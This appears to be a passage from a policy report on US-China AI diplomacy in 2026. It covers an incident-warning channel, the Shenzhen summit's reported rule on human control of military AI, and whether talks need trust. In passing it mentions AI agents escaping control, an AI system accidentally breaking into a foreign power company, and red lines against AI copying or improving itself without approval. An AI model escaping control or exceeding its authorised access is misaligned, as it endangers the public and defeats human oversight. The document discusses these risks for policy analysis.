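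A government may also prefer to keep quiet about an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American AI system accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company. If China notices without a warning, there is a 10 per cent chance that it mistakes the break-in for an attack and retaliates, doing 100 units of harm to the United States. A warning reduces that chance to 2 per cent. If China is certain to notice, the warning reduces the expected harm by 8 units, which may outweigh some embarrassment and the loss of a few secrets.

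But if China has only a one-in-five chance of noticing the incident, the chance of retaliation without a warning is also 2 per cent, so a warning does not reduce the risk. The channel should therefore work best for incidents that the other side would probably discover anyway. A government might still report a hidden incident if it needed the other side's help to contain the system, which is also when a warning would matter most.

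### Did the November dialogue take place?

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was more cautious the same day. He described technical-level conversations, called the subject "a work in progress" and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

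Officials had therefore been talking, but it is unclear whether they held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

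Bessent described the rule in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could cover a drone choosing a target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would let a drone choose its own targets once an officer had approved the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the rule would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because the only difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be its code.

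The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no agreed rule on military AI. It records Xi saying the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but BigGo is a news aggregator and neither government seems to have published any such guardrails. For now, the military rule is best treated as an American description of a conversation. If Beijing understands the rule the same way, it goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

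Trump also opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

### Warmer relations or alarm?

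The September agreements followed both a thaw in relations and a scare. The setting of the talks is part of the evidence that the thaw may have helped. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI within the trade consultations, and Trump and Xi extended the trade truce at the summit that produced the incident channel. In 2025, when the trade war was at its worst, the two governments reached no agreements on AI.

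The alarm about AI came from the American AI companies. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September, and that a senior safety researcher there warned of a 10 per cent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's development. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called for governments to set up secure channels for sharing threat information. On 21 September, Sing Tao's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) listed AI agents that escape control among the main risks the new talks were meant to address.

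The scare probably did not start the contacts. American and Chinese officials had already argued about distillation in July. By 7 September journalists were asking about reports that an AI dialogue would be held within weeks, and the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the two sides were in touch on the subject, according to Shao and Feng (2026), in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*. The thaw better explains why the two governments held a summit, and the scare better explains why they used it to announce a channel for incidents, but this is a guess without records of the negotiations.

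The dates are consistent with the weak thesis that hostility makes agreements rarer. They don't show that a thaw in relations was necessary, because the Lima statement came without one.

Ng calls the current relationship a "fragile rapprochement", but it is a détente as this report uses the terms. Trump and Xi have not settled their governments' disputes over Taiwan or advanced chips, and their technological rivalry has continued, as the accusations of copying and the new chip limits show. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) uses the word "detente" and reports analysts' doubts that it will last. These months are therefore evidence against the claim that rivals need rapprochement before they can agree on anything. They do not test Gray's claim about meaningful limits, because neither government has accepted such a limit.

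### Cooperation without trust

Chinese officials present cooperation on AI as part of a better political relationship. In late September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an integral part of building relations of "constructive strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and equality, as Xinhua reported in Russian. He also said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to make cooperation the main theme of the relationship and keep their differences under control, according to Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

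The view that arms control follows political rapprochement gives Beijing a reason to keep talking while relations are good, but it could also justify suspending the AI talks if relations sour, as China has done before with nuclear talks. In Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan in the same conversation as AI and warned against "major setbacks" in relations. If Beijing treats the incident channel as a reward for good relations, the channel may stop working in a crisis over Taiwan, when either side might most easily mistake an AI accident for an attack.

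Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the leaders' personal diplomacy matters, but that the new working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggest an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". On this view, officials who deal with each other regularly may keep cooperating even if the leaders fall out.

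Bessent's argument depends less on friendship. He said in New York that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", and he thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. But he also thinks the two countries can compete and still keep humans involved in major military operations, since each government can gain from that rule however much it distrusts the other. Rubio likewise expects both governments to follow their own interests. Both positions are close to Fox's view in 1960 that the parties to an agreement need only expect to gain from it, although Fox had in mind agreements that they could check.

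Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts told ABC that modest steps might still lead to deeper cooperation as more people use AI.

### Modest talks or limits?

Supporters of modest, technical talks want the two governments to start by agreeing on what counts as an incident and sharing methods for testing models. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, similarly argued for starting with farm trade, where the governments can show results quickly and build more trust than they could by starting with AI or chips. Within AI, the same reasoning favours accident reports over limits on training. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)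 reports on a discussion at the Brookings Institution that was also practical in approach. Fujimoto and Benz prefer confidence-building measures too, and the case for these is stronger because most methods of verifying limits on AI are not ready.

Technical talks also carry risks. A test that shows a model can help break into a power grid also shows how capable the model is, and a rival could use the same test to improve its own model. The two sides can reduce this danger by exchanging methods but not results, though each would then learn less about the other's systems.

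The stronger objection is that modest talks don't address the main danger, which is that a company could train an AI system it cannot control. Warnings come only after something has gone wrong, and rules about military decisions don't restrict what companies train. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and called for red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want the two governments to go further and cap training. If they are right about how soon developers might build superintelligence, there may be too little time to build trust through years of smaller steps. Small steps may also never lead to limits, just as the India–Pakistan pact on nuclear sites did not.

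The slowdowns that Amodei and Altman announced may have made limits slightly easier to propose. If leading American companies are already holding back, the American government would give up less by signing a limit that also bound China, as was the case with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and Trump played down the need to slow. Trump would also have to persuade Beijing that the American companies had really slowed, which outsiders cannot easily check.

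I think technical talks make more sense as a first step than as a policy for the next several years. Officials could use them to work out how each country might verify a limit on AI training, without committing either country to accept one. They would then have a proposal ready if a serious incident changed their leaders' minds. Neither government has announced that this work is on the agenda.
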